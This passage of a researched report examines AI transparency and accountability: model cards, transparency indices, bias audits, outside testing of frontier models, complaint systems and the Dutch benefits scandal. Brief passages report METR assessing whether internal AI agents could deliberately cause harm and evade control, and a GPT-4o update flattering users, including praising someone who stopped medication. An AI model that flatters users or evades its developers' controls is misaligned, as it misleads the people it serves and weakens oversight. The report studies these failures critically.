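The scorecard's weights determine which gaps look serious. Red-team results are worth one point, a token count two, and tests of fairness and bias three. A developer could withhold every red-team result and fairness test and still score 96. The design is also a little unclear, since the paper describes 23 subsections but lists weights for 36.

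Three language models graded what a web search found about each of 50 models, and the majority decided each grade. Grading all 50 cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The biggest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

In the same month, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) ranked 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney came joint last with 14.

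Part of the disagreement about xAI may come from timing, because the index assessed Grok 3 while the *Atlas* review covered the later Grok 4.1. The two teams also asked different questions. Much of the index concerns the company rather than the model, including its data sources, computing power and customers. xAI scored zero on disclosing how it acquired its data. An agency that wanted to buy from a "transparent" developer could cite one ranking in xAI's favour and the other against it.

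The index was scored more carefully than the automated scorecard, but its scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into responding. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then clarify or add to their disclosures, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. Seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14 in 2024, and the researchers searched public sources for information on the other six.

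The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The fall exaggerates how much companies changed their behaviour, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues made many of the others stricter, added 55 new ones and scored some companies for the first time. But some companies did publish less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

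Companies also disclosed more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM gave outsiders enough to rerun its risk tests. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, while published risks could invite lawsuits. This fits the theory that sellers reveal quality when buyers will pay for it. IBM's 95 points are good evidence that a company can disclose far more than its competitors do, but they don't show that its models harm fewer people.

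### What people who adapt a model cannot learn

Developers who plan to modify an open-weight model need more from its card than those who will use it unchanged. In August 2026, Chae and colleagues argued that current cards fail developers who modify models. They examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 498 had a card and 376 had fields related to safety. Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, and words about harmful bias in 183.

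Chae and colleagues object that many safety statements are impossible to test, in addition to the "hidden heritage" problem, in which a card omits the older systems that shaped a model. A developer may warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions that produced them. An agency that fine-tuned the model on old benefit claims would then have no test to repeat and no earlier result for judging whether fine-tuning had made the problem worse.

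Even fewer cards, only 106, referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists what the developer forbids people to do with the model. Alibaba, for instance, has a usage policy for its Qwen models but does not mention it in their cards. About 61% of the 500 models had permissive open-source licences, whose broad terms conflict with such restrictions. An agency could use a model in a way its developer had forbidden and find no warning in the card or the licence.

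Chae and colleagues also found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms its card contained. The company that made the model mattered more. In the 2022 figures, the most downloaded models had the fullest cards, but Liang and colleagues were comparing the top 100 with tens of thousands of mostly obscure models, while Chae and colleagues looked only within the top 500. Among already popular models, users don't appear to favour those with more safety documentation.

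### Cards written by language models

Software already writes parts of some cards. In the 2022 data, 542 of the 639 environmental sections appeared to come from tools that build models automatically. Those tools could report carbon emissions from training because they tracked them. But a language model asked to write a whole card usually has only the developer's existing documents to draw on.

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer tested this on 48 popular models in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). They chose models with long, human-written cards, which should have been among the better ones. But 44 of the 48 cards had no results for combinations of factors, such as seasonal work combined with a recent change of address, although Mitchell and colleagues had asked for such results when they first proposed model cards.

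Their system wrote a new card for each model from its research paper, configuration files and other technical material. Two language models then served as judges, checking every section against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. The judges rated 26 of the 48 cards entirely correct. The other 22 each had one to three faulty sections. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong dataset size. Another 23% were unsupported guesses, and the rest were citations that the judges could not verify.

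Some of the errors began with the developers. The paper for Whisper, a speech-recognition model, described 80 channels of audio input, but the configuration file for the version being tested specified 128. The new card repeated the paper's figure. The judges could catch that mistake because the two sources conflicted. They would have passed a false figure that appeared in every file, because the test treated a statement as correct if it matched the developer's records.

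The automatic cards filled some blanks. For example, the number with no stated cut-off score fell from 45 to 33. But 41 of the 48 still had no results for combinations of factors. A language model can help a busy agency by finding a result on page 30 of a paper, but only if someone ran the test.

A larger study, *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), assembled 2,541 reference cards for models and datasets, then asked ten language models to write cards from the research papers alone. It scored the completeness of the cards separately from the quality of the writing. On model cards, Gemma-3-27B filled 73% of the fields that were filled in the references, while GPT-5-Mini filled only 22%. Yet automated judges rated GPT-5-Mini higher for quality, at 4.28 out of 5 compared with 3.94. Language models had also drafted the reference cards, although human experts checked samples, so these scores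 measure agreement with the references and apparent quality more than accuracy.

The systems did worst on abstract subjects such as ethics, where they filled fewer than half of the expected fields on average. While building the reference cards, Zhang and colleagues had noticed that three language models produced unusually similar text about ethics, which they attribute mostly to a lack of material in the sources. If a paper doesn't discuss who might be hurt, different models can produce similar text with little content.

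Adding text to a model card gives readers more evidence about the model only if that text would have been different for a different model. A warning that "the model may reflect biases in its training data" applies equally to a sound benefits model and a harmful one, so it should not change the reader's estimate of the risk. A table of refusal rates by work pattern and address could change that estimate a great deal. Completeness scores give credit for both kinds of text, and automatic writing makes generic warnings almost effortless to produce. As automatic writing spreads, a filled field will become weaker evidence that a developer has thought about the subject.

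### Records of training data

A wrong entry in a provenance record can mislead anyone who later uses the dataset. The Data Provenance Initiative found that popular hosting sites often omitted a dataset's licence or listed the wrong one. A developer could follow the listed licence and still breach the terms the dataset's creator set.

Large developers publish little about their data. The 2025 index has five indicators on data properties, which cover size, languages, subject matter, outside access and whether anyone could rebuild the dataset. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies satisfied none of them, and the average score was 15%. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing more, but IBM satisfied every indicator on data, so this pressure doesn't stop every company.

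Developers can release a model's weights without revealing what went into them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together.

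Neither study measures compliance with the new legal duties to summarise training data. The index assessed models chosen in May 2025, before the EU's duty began, and Mozilla's standard requires much more detail than a public summary. Outsiders could fairly easily count how many developers have posted the required documents, but they would need access to the data itself to check whether a summary was accurate.

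### Whether content labels survive an upload

A mark on a fake video helps the person depicted or the viewers only if it survives when someone posts the video. Researchers can test this by uploading AI-generated files and checking what each platform does with them.

The online publication Indicator ran such a test in October 2025 and repeated it in March 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten popular tools in September 2026 to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the 17 files to four platforms (only the videos to YouTube) and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

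| Test | Uploads | Share labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 516 posts across five platforms | 33% overall; Pinterest did best, at 55% |
| March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, posted to five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| September 2026 | 59 uploads across four platforms | 61% overall; Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

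Labelling seems to have improved, although the tests used different tools and platforms. The change at Instagram looks real. It labelled only 15 of 105 images from Google, Meta and OpenAI in March, but all five files from those companies in September. Five files is a tiny sample, and Rijsbosch and colleagues posted everything from a single account, so the exact rates could easily shift in a larger test.

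Few of the failures in September were due to missing marks, because 15 of the 17 files carried signals that free tools could detect. Some platforms overlooked signals from other companies' tools. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, reported that in March Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Results also varied over time, with YouTube labelling all the OpenAI content in March but missing the one OpenAI video it received in September.

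Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts to see which of the original marks remained. The platforms had stripped most of them, but OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still detect their companies' content. A woman who saved a fake video of herself from one of these sites would probably find no signed manifest in the file. She might still learn which tool had made it if the tool was OpenAI's or Google's and she knew to try each company's checker.

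The uploads came from researchers who had left the marks intact, which someone trying to deceive people has little reason to do. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 real posts, mostly by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and examined 500 by hand. Searches on these risky subjects turned up 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 47%. Where view counts were available, deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

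Even that rate depends on the researchers' ability to recognise a deepfake. They counted a post only if they saw clear signs of generation or manipulation, so the most convincing fakes may be missing from the sample. Five posts they had left out turned out to have an AI label. The study also excluded posts that the platforms had already removed, so it can't show how well the platforms deal with deepfakes overall.

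Rijsbosch and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling some content made people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that had no label. Labels may also be hard to find. On Instagram, 40% of the labels in the full collection appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

Even a perfect label would do little for the person shown in a fake nude. Viewers would know the picture was artificial, but it would still be online.

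### Whether anyone found a harm by reading

None of these studies traces the discovery of a harm to someone who had read a model card or a provenance record. They measured only entries, scores and labels, so they can't show how often these documents lead outsiders to a harm.

The EU requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not use it to measure how much AI content the platforms label, because it has no filter for labelling decisions and only Instagram and X appeared to use its tag for synthetic media. The researchers had to upload and examine posts themselves.

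A more direct study would start from known harms and check what the developer had published beforehand. If the benefits model's card had reported the 25% refusal rate and the agency had used the model on those claimants anyway, a fuller card would have made no difference. If the card had given only the 2.3% average, adding the 25% rate might have warned the agency in time.

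## Audits of systems in use and what followed them

Outsiders who can test a product themselves don't have to wait for its developer to publish anything. The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru used the programs as any software developer could, without the companies' help.

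### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86% of another, so a program could score well on either while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About 46% had darker skin and 45% were women.

The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. Their average error rates ran from 6% to 12%, but darker-skinned women, who appeared in 21% of the photographs, accounted for more than 60% of each program's mistakes. Poor photographs could not fully explain this, because the South African pictures were sharp and consistent, and Microsoft's only mistakes on them were with darker-skinned women.

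The companies received the results in December 2017, and *The New York Times* named them in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its program after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. In August 2018, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

| Error rate | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
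|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

All three companies in the original audit, *Gender Shades*, improved their systems, mostly for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had found they served worst. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women in 2018 was close to IBM's before the audit.

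### How far the audit caused the repairs

The timing and the companies' own statements suggest that the audit had an effect, but the comparison cannot show how large it was. Nobody ran the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows whether they were improving too. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 49% that year, it would have improved as much as IBM without any public criticism. Companies also update their software regularly, so some of the improvements may have been in development before the audit. Darker-skinned women predictably saw the largest gains, since an error rate of zero for lighter-skinned men cannot fall.

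Kairos is also a poor comparison for the audited companies because its chief executive responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, which is partly why Raji and Buolamwini chose it. A better-controlled study would have tested all five companies at the start, published the results for a random few and then retested all five. But the researchers would have had to withhold findings of serious faults in the other products for months.

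The new scores may also overstate the programs' accuracy. The researchers had not shared their photographs, but they had published enough detail for a company to rebuild the collection and tune its program to it. Scores also depend on which answers are counted. When IBM ran its own version of the test, it counted only answers in which its program was at least 99% confident. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found.

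Fixing a system's errors on one task may not fix them on others. NIST later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false match usually does more harm than a wrong gender label. IBM's efforts to diversify its data also created a new problem for outsiders, because the company collected faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose users had never agreed to have their pictures used for face recognition.

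In June 2020, during widespread protests for racial equality, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would wait for a federal law before selling to the police. These decisions did more for people at risk of wrongful arrest than a more accurate gender classifier could have. *Gender Shades* had given campaigners evidence to cite, but the protests were probably the more immediate cause of the companies' decisions.

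### New York's law on hiring tools

Two researchers carried out *Gender Shades* on their own initiative. In July 2023, New York City began requiring employers to arrange audits of some hiring software under Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

An employer covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. It must post the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

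The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women to the interview stage, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could report a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might face a discrimination case under other laws.

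In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to employers to ask what the students had missed. The 26 replies revealed two more audits.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
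|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also drew on a list that included employers from an earlier search for published audits, which may have raised the 5% figure. On the other hand, the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

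Even a determined candidate would struggle to find and use the audits. Students often gave up after clicking through well over a dozen pages, and many confused the audits with diversity statements or privacy notices. None of the audits explained its figures well enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same program to score candidates. One gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 35%, so it must publish an audit. The other reverses those weights and doesn't have to. Candidates see the same online test in both cases, so they can't tell from the test whether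 the law applies.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have hidden a bad result, posted the audit somewhere obscure, or sent its notices by email. The search results therefore can't show what share of covered employers complied. If only the 18 employers that posted audits had covered tools, every covered employer obeyed that part of the law. If half of the 391 had covered tools, about 9% did.

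Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law had changed that employer's behaviour, but a search of its website would have shown only that no audit was posted.

The published results are also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Some of those auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York removed an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not answer the researchers' questions.

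An employer with a bad audit result has good reason to keep it private. The fines can reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the audit would be evidence against the employer. Under Local Law 144, an employer that stays silent about a poor tool looks just like one with no tool, so outsiders cannot treat silence as a sign of a bad result, as the economic theory of disclosure says they otherwise would.

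A public register could remove much of this doubt if every employer had to state whether it used automated hiring software and explain any exemption it claimed. Regulators could then check a random sample of the exemptions. The city instead relied on candidates to complain about tools they often could not identify.

### What the Comptroller found

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined two years of work by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. They made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that candidates had no grievances.

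The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven breaches, but so large a gap suggests that the department missed faults even in documents it had reviewed. The staff also reported that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

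The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could help most, because an inspector could ask how much weight the employer gives a score. But under these promises, each employer still decides first whether the law covers its tool.

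Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers who advise employers, describe amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. The amendments require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit discriminatory uses. A rejected candidate in Illinois can therefore object to the discrimination itself, whereas Local Law 144 only requires employers to measure it and publish the result.

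### Outside tests of frontier models

Companies that build frontier models have mostly given outside assessors access through private agreements. Brundage and colleagues reviewed these agreements as they stood in January 2026. Most assessors had only black-box access. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. They also had far less money and computing power than the company's own testers.

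A few outside evaluators had more access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and METR and Apollo Research ran pilots with developers. Even so, Brundage and colleagues knew of no access beyond API testing, some unpublished documents, the models' written reasoning, versions trained not to refuse requests, private assurances from the company and a single staff interview.

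miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the length of several tests from reports by the assessors and developers. SecureBio, which appears in the table below, specialises in biological risks.

| Model | Assessor | Date | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | February 2025 | About one week |
| GPT-5 | METR | July 2025 | Three weeks |
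| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | November 2025 | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | April 2026 | Eight days |

METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model six days later, on 7 August. That might be enough time to adjust a filter, but it is hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again.

Assessors also had trouble finding out which model they were testing. Companies updated models partway through an evaluation, limited the number of questions, or switched to a weaker version at busy times without telling anyone. A result showing no problems may then apply to a version that few customers will use.

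METR got considerably more access in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could deliberately cause harm, whether they might try, and whether anyone would stop them. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR also saw unpublished evidence about how the companies control their agents.

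According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which parts of their unpublished evidence METR could make public, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR also stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR had seen the redacted material.

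METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that METR ran a second exercise from August to October, and evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) confirms that METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

These arrangements are still more open than most. Companies usually negotiate contracts with assessors in private, including what the assessors may publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release.

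The review by Brundage and colleagues does not name any model release that was delayed, or any safeguard that was changed, because of an outside assessor's finding. It does describe outsiders influencing documents. For example, OpenAI invited critiques of its draft risk assessment for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research, described earlier, also concerned a document, and Anthropic could have answered it with better evidence without changing the model.

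This is weak evidence that assessments change nothing, because a developer could fix a fault during testing and the contract might prevent the assessor from mentioning it. Developers could show whether assessments lead to fixes by publishing each assessor's findings, the action taken and the date, with dangerous details removed. Otherwise, the public may learn that an assessor found a weakness but not whether anyone fixed it.

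The tests concentrate on deception and on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, any of which could hurt large numbers of outsiders. Like the new audit laws, they do not cover harms such as the wrongful benefit refusals.

### Whether audits lead to change

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by regulators, journalists, law firms, campaigners and consultants. They concluded that only some audits achieve the accountability the auditors seek, and that effects such as a product recall, a redesign or a new regulation are "fairly uncommon".

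Many of the academic studies had little chance of achieving such effects. Companies disclose so little about their training data that researchers often audit a public dataset or an open-source program as a stand-in for a commercial product, and no company has to answer for the result. The review also drew its academic papers mainly from computing conferences, whose audiences include few people with the power to withdraw a product. A low success rate among these papers does not mean that an audit aimed at a particular company would fail.

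Kun reads the same review more hopefully and stresses that audits outside universities often lead to sanctions or changes. For example, the UK Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. But regulators can choose cases they expect to win and demand evidence that a researcher would never see, so their record shows what audits can do when backed by legal power. A company can also pay a fine without compensating anyone.

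The famous successes are also a biased sample, because people remember the audits that worked. A fairer estimate of how often audits work would require listing audits before anyone knew their results, then checking each product a year or two later. *Gender Shades* is unusual in having had such a follow-up check.

Birhane and colleagues are probably right that most audits change little, but *Gender Shades* suggests some conditions that help one succeed. It named three competitors at once, so each had reason to fear looking worse than the others. It reported error rates for each that outsiders could measure again. The companies also had a fairly straightforward fix in better training data, which IBM and Microsoft both emphasised. Audits under New York's law lacked most of these conditions. An employer with a poor result had no duty to improve, and publishing the result could expose it to a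 lawsuit.

If a newspaper reported that a benefits model wrongly refused a quarter of seasonal workers who had recently moved, the developer might well release a better version within months, especially if rival models did not have the same fault. That would help future claimants, but not the 400 people the agency had already refused.

According to Kun, Birhane and colleagues also warn that audits can do harm when a powerful organisation uses one to appear accountable when it isn't, which they call "audit-washing". The New York audits show how easily this could happen. Across the published reports, employers left out 20% of the impact ratios because the groups made up less than 2% of the data, as the city's rules allow. Most of the missing figures were for Indigenous groups. An employer could truthfully advertise that its hiring tool had undergone an independent bias audit, and an Indigenous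 applicant would have no way of knowing that the audit had not covered her group.

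## Complaints, incident reports and cases after release

Auditors can examine only a few systems, so faults in the rest may go unnoticed until the people they hurt complain. The best figures on complaints come from social media and shopping sites, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to count them.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The DSA lets users challenge a platform that removes their post, suspends their account or leaves up something they reported. They can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body, or go to court. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine of these independent bodies. They are usually free for users, but their decisions do not bind the platforms.

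The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves in the Act's first two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures platforms reported for the second half of 2025.

| Who decided | Cases decided | Decided against the platform |
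|---|---|---|
| The platform itself | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| An independent dispute body | 7,770 | 85.5% |

The first row omits 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, for which Google disclosed no outcomes. Users took 14,989 disputes to independent bodies in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided.

The 85.5% exaggerates how often an independent reviewer found a platform's decision wrong. When a platform fails to send the disputed post, the dispute body may decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) separates these cases. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre made 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 were defaults. Platforms lost 88% of all the cases, but only 59% of the 2,907 in which the centre saw the content. The 59% is the better guide to the platforms' judgement, and the number of defaults shows how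 seldom they cooperated. More than 5,000 people brought eligible cases about suspended accounts, but the centre received enough material to decide fewer than 150 of them on their merits.

Users who win a dispute may still not get what they asked for. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks these outcomes. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that in 2025 users got what they asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok, but in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that platforms should comply more often.

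Some of these complaints concern harm to outsiders. In 39% of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, people wanted a platform to take down someone else's content, such as hateful posts about Roma people or migrants. When the centre reviewed cases where a platform had left up reported hate speech, it disagreed with the platform 70% of the time. Such posts can harm people who don't use the platform, even if they never see the posts, and these people are unlikely to report them.

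A reversal rate is also a poor estimate of how often a system makes mistakes. Suppose the benefits model refuses 3,000 claimants, 400 of them wrongly. If 100 of the 3,000 appeal and 30 win, the reversal rate is 30%, but only 13% of the refusals are wrong, and the appeals correct 30 of the 400 mistakes. Differences between companies are hard to interpret too. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users challenged and YouTube 9.6%, which could mean that YouTube makes fewer mistakes or that it admits fewer. The DSA totals also combine decisions made by software and by people, so they don't measure the error rate of AI.

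### What incident databases count

Public incident databases cover many more kinds of AI, but they depend on what journalists report and what editors look for. The AI Incident Database added 101 entries between August and October 2025 and 148 between May and July 2026, according to two editions of *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025, 2026).

At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who compiles the roundups, had noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched, so the increase of almost half does not mean that harm rose by half.

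Entries can also appear long after the event. One new entry concerns a woman in Maryland whom police allegedly arrested by mistake in 2021 after a face-recognition search. The number of entries does not show how many people were hurt. One entry covers a couple who paid a scammer for a missing puppy's vet bill, and another covers more than 8,000 people whom the chat service Discord reportedly banned by mistake.

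The OECD uses software to collect AI incidents from the news. By early December 2026 its monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, roughly twelve times as many entries as the AI Incident Database had in July. Much of the gap must come from different methods and definitions. For example, one recent OECD entry is a Dutch company's lawsuit over the use of its product database to train ChatGPT, which many people would not call an AI accident.

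Trends in reported AI incidents are hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but the OECD's monitor shows incidents falling as a share of all news about AI. Both could be true if harm, AI use and press interest were growing at different speeds.

Mandatory reports should depend less on the press, because companies have to file them even if no journalist is interested. American regulators have required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and they publish the data. The newer laws on frontier AI provide no comparable figures for 2026, because California's first summary is not due until 2027 and the EU's reports go to regulators, not the public.

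### The people who cannot complain

People cannot complain about an AI system's judgment if they do not know it judged them. A job applicant may be rejected without learning that software scored her application. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an allegation that hiring tools from the company Eightfold secretly scored applicants. Scam victims eventually discover that their money is gone, which may help explain why 27 of the 148 new entries fall in the group for scams and impersonation and only five in the group for jobs, pricing and profiling.

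People who know about a decision may still not know that they can challenge it. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reports that Appeals Centre Europe criticised platforms' weak efforts to tell users about their rights, although the DSA requires them to do so.

This bias can hide which group a system harms, as well as how many people it harms. The benefits model wrongly refused 160 seasonal workers and 240 other people. Suppose 24 of the other 240 complain but only two of the seasonal workers do, because most are away for the harvest when the letter arrives. Seasonal workers then make up 8% of the complaints. They also make up 8% of eligible claimants, so a clerk comparing the two figures would see nothing unusual, even though these workers received 40% of the wrongful refusals.

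The agency could correct for this by checking a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints would still help it find individual mistakes quickly. But a low number of complaints is reassuring only if the agency knows that the people affected received a clear notice and could respond to it.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Dutch parents complained, but for years their complaints made little difference. From 2013, the country's tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare-benefit claims staff would check. Not having Dutch nationality could raise a claim's risk score. Amnesty International found in 2021 that staff reviewing a high-risk claim received no explanation of its score.

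The model was only part of the problem. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies for fraud, and stopped payments to their clients without proof against each family. They interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefits over small mistakes, such as a missing signature. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent families for checks, but the authority would still have treated those it caught in a mistake just as harshly.

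Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childminding agency, noticed in 2014 that the authority had stopped payments to many of the agency's clients. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of about 230 families. The same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

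People had noticed the harm, recorded it and told officials who could act, but who did not. Appeals to the courts offered little protection either, because the highest administrative court accepted the strict repayment rule until October 2019. Two journalists, at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and two persistent members of parliament turned the families' complaints into a national scandal.

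A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It promised each affected parent at least €30,000, though many waited years for a full settlement. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but by then some parents had been in debt for most of their children's school years.

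### An overly flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI responded quickly to complaints about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company released the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon posted examples of the model praising foolish plans and agreeing with whatever they told it. The model congratulated one person who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

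In an explanation published that May, OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good before the release and that people who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

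Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened other signals that limited flattery. These ratings leave out people who are affected by an answer but aren't the user. If a chatbot encourages a man to quit his job and spend the family's savings on a bad idea, he may give the answer a thumbs-up, but his wife has no way to rate it.

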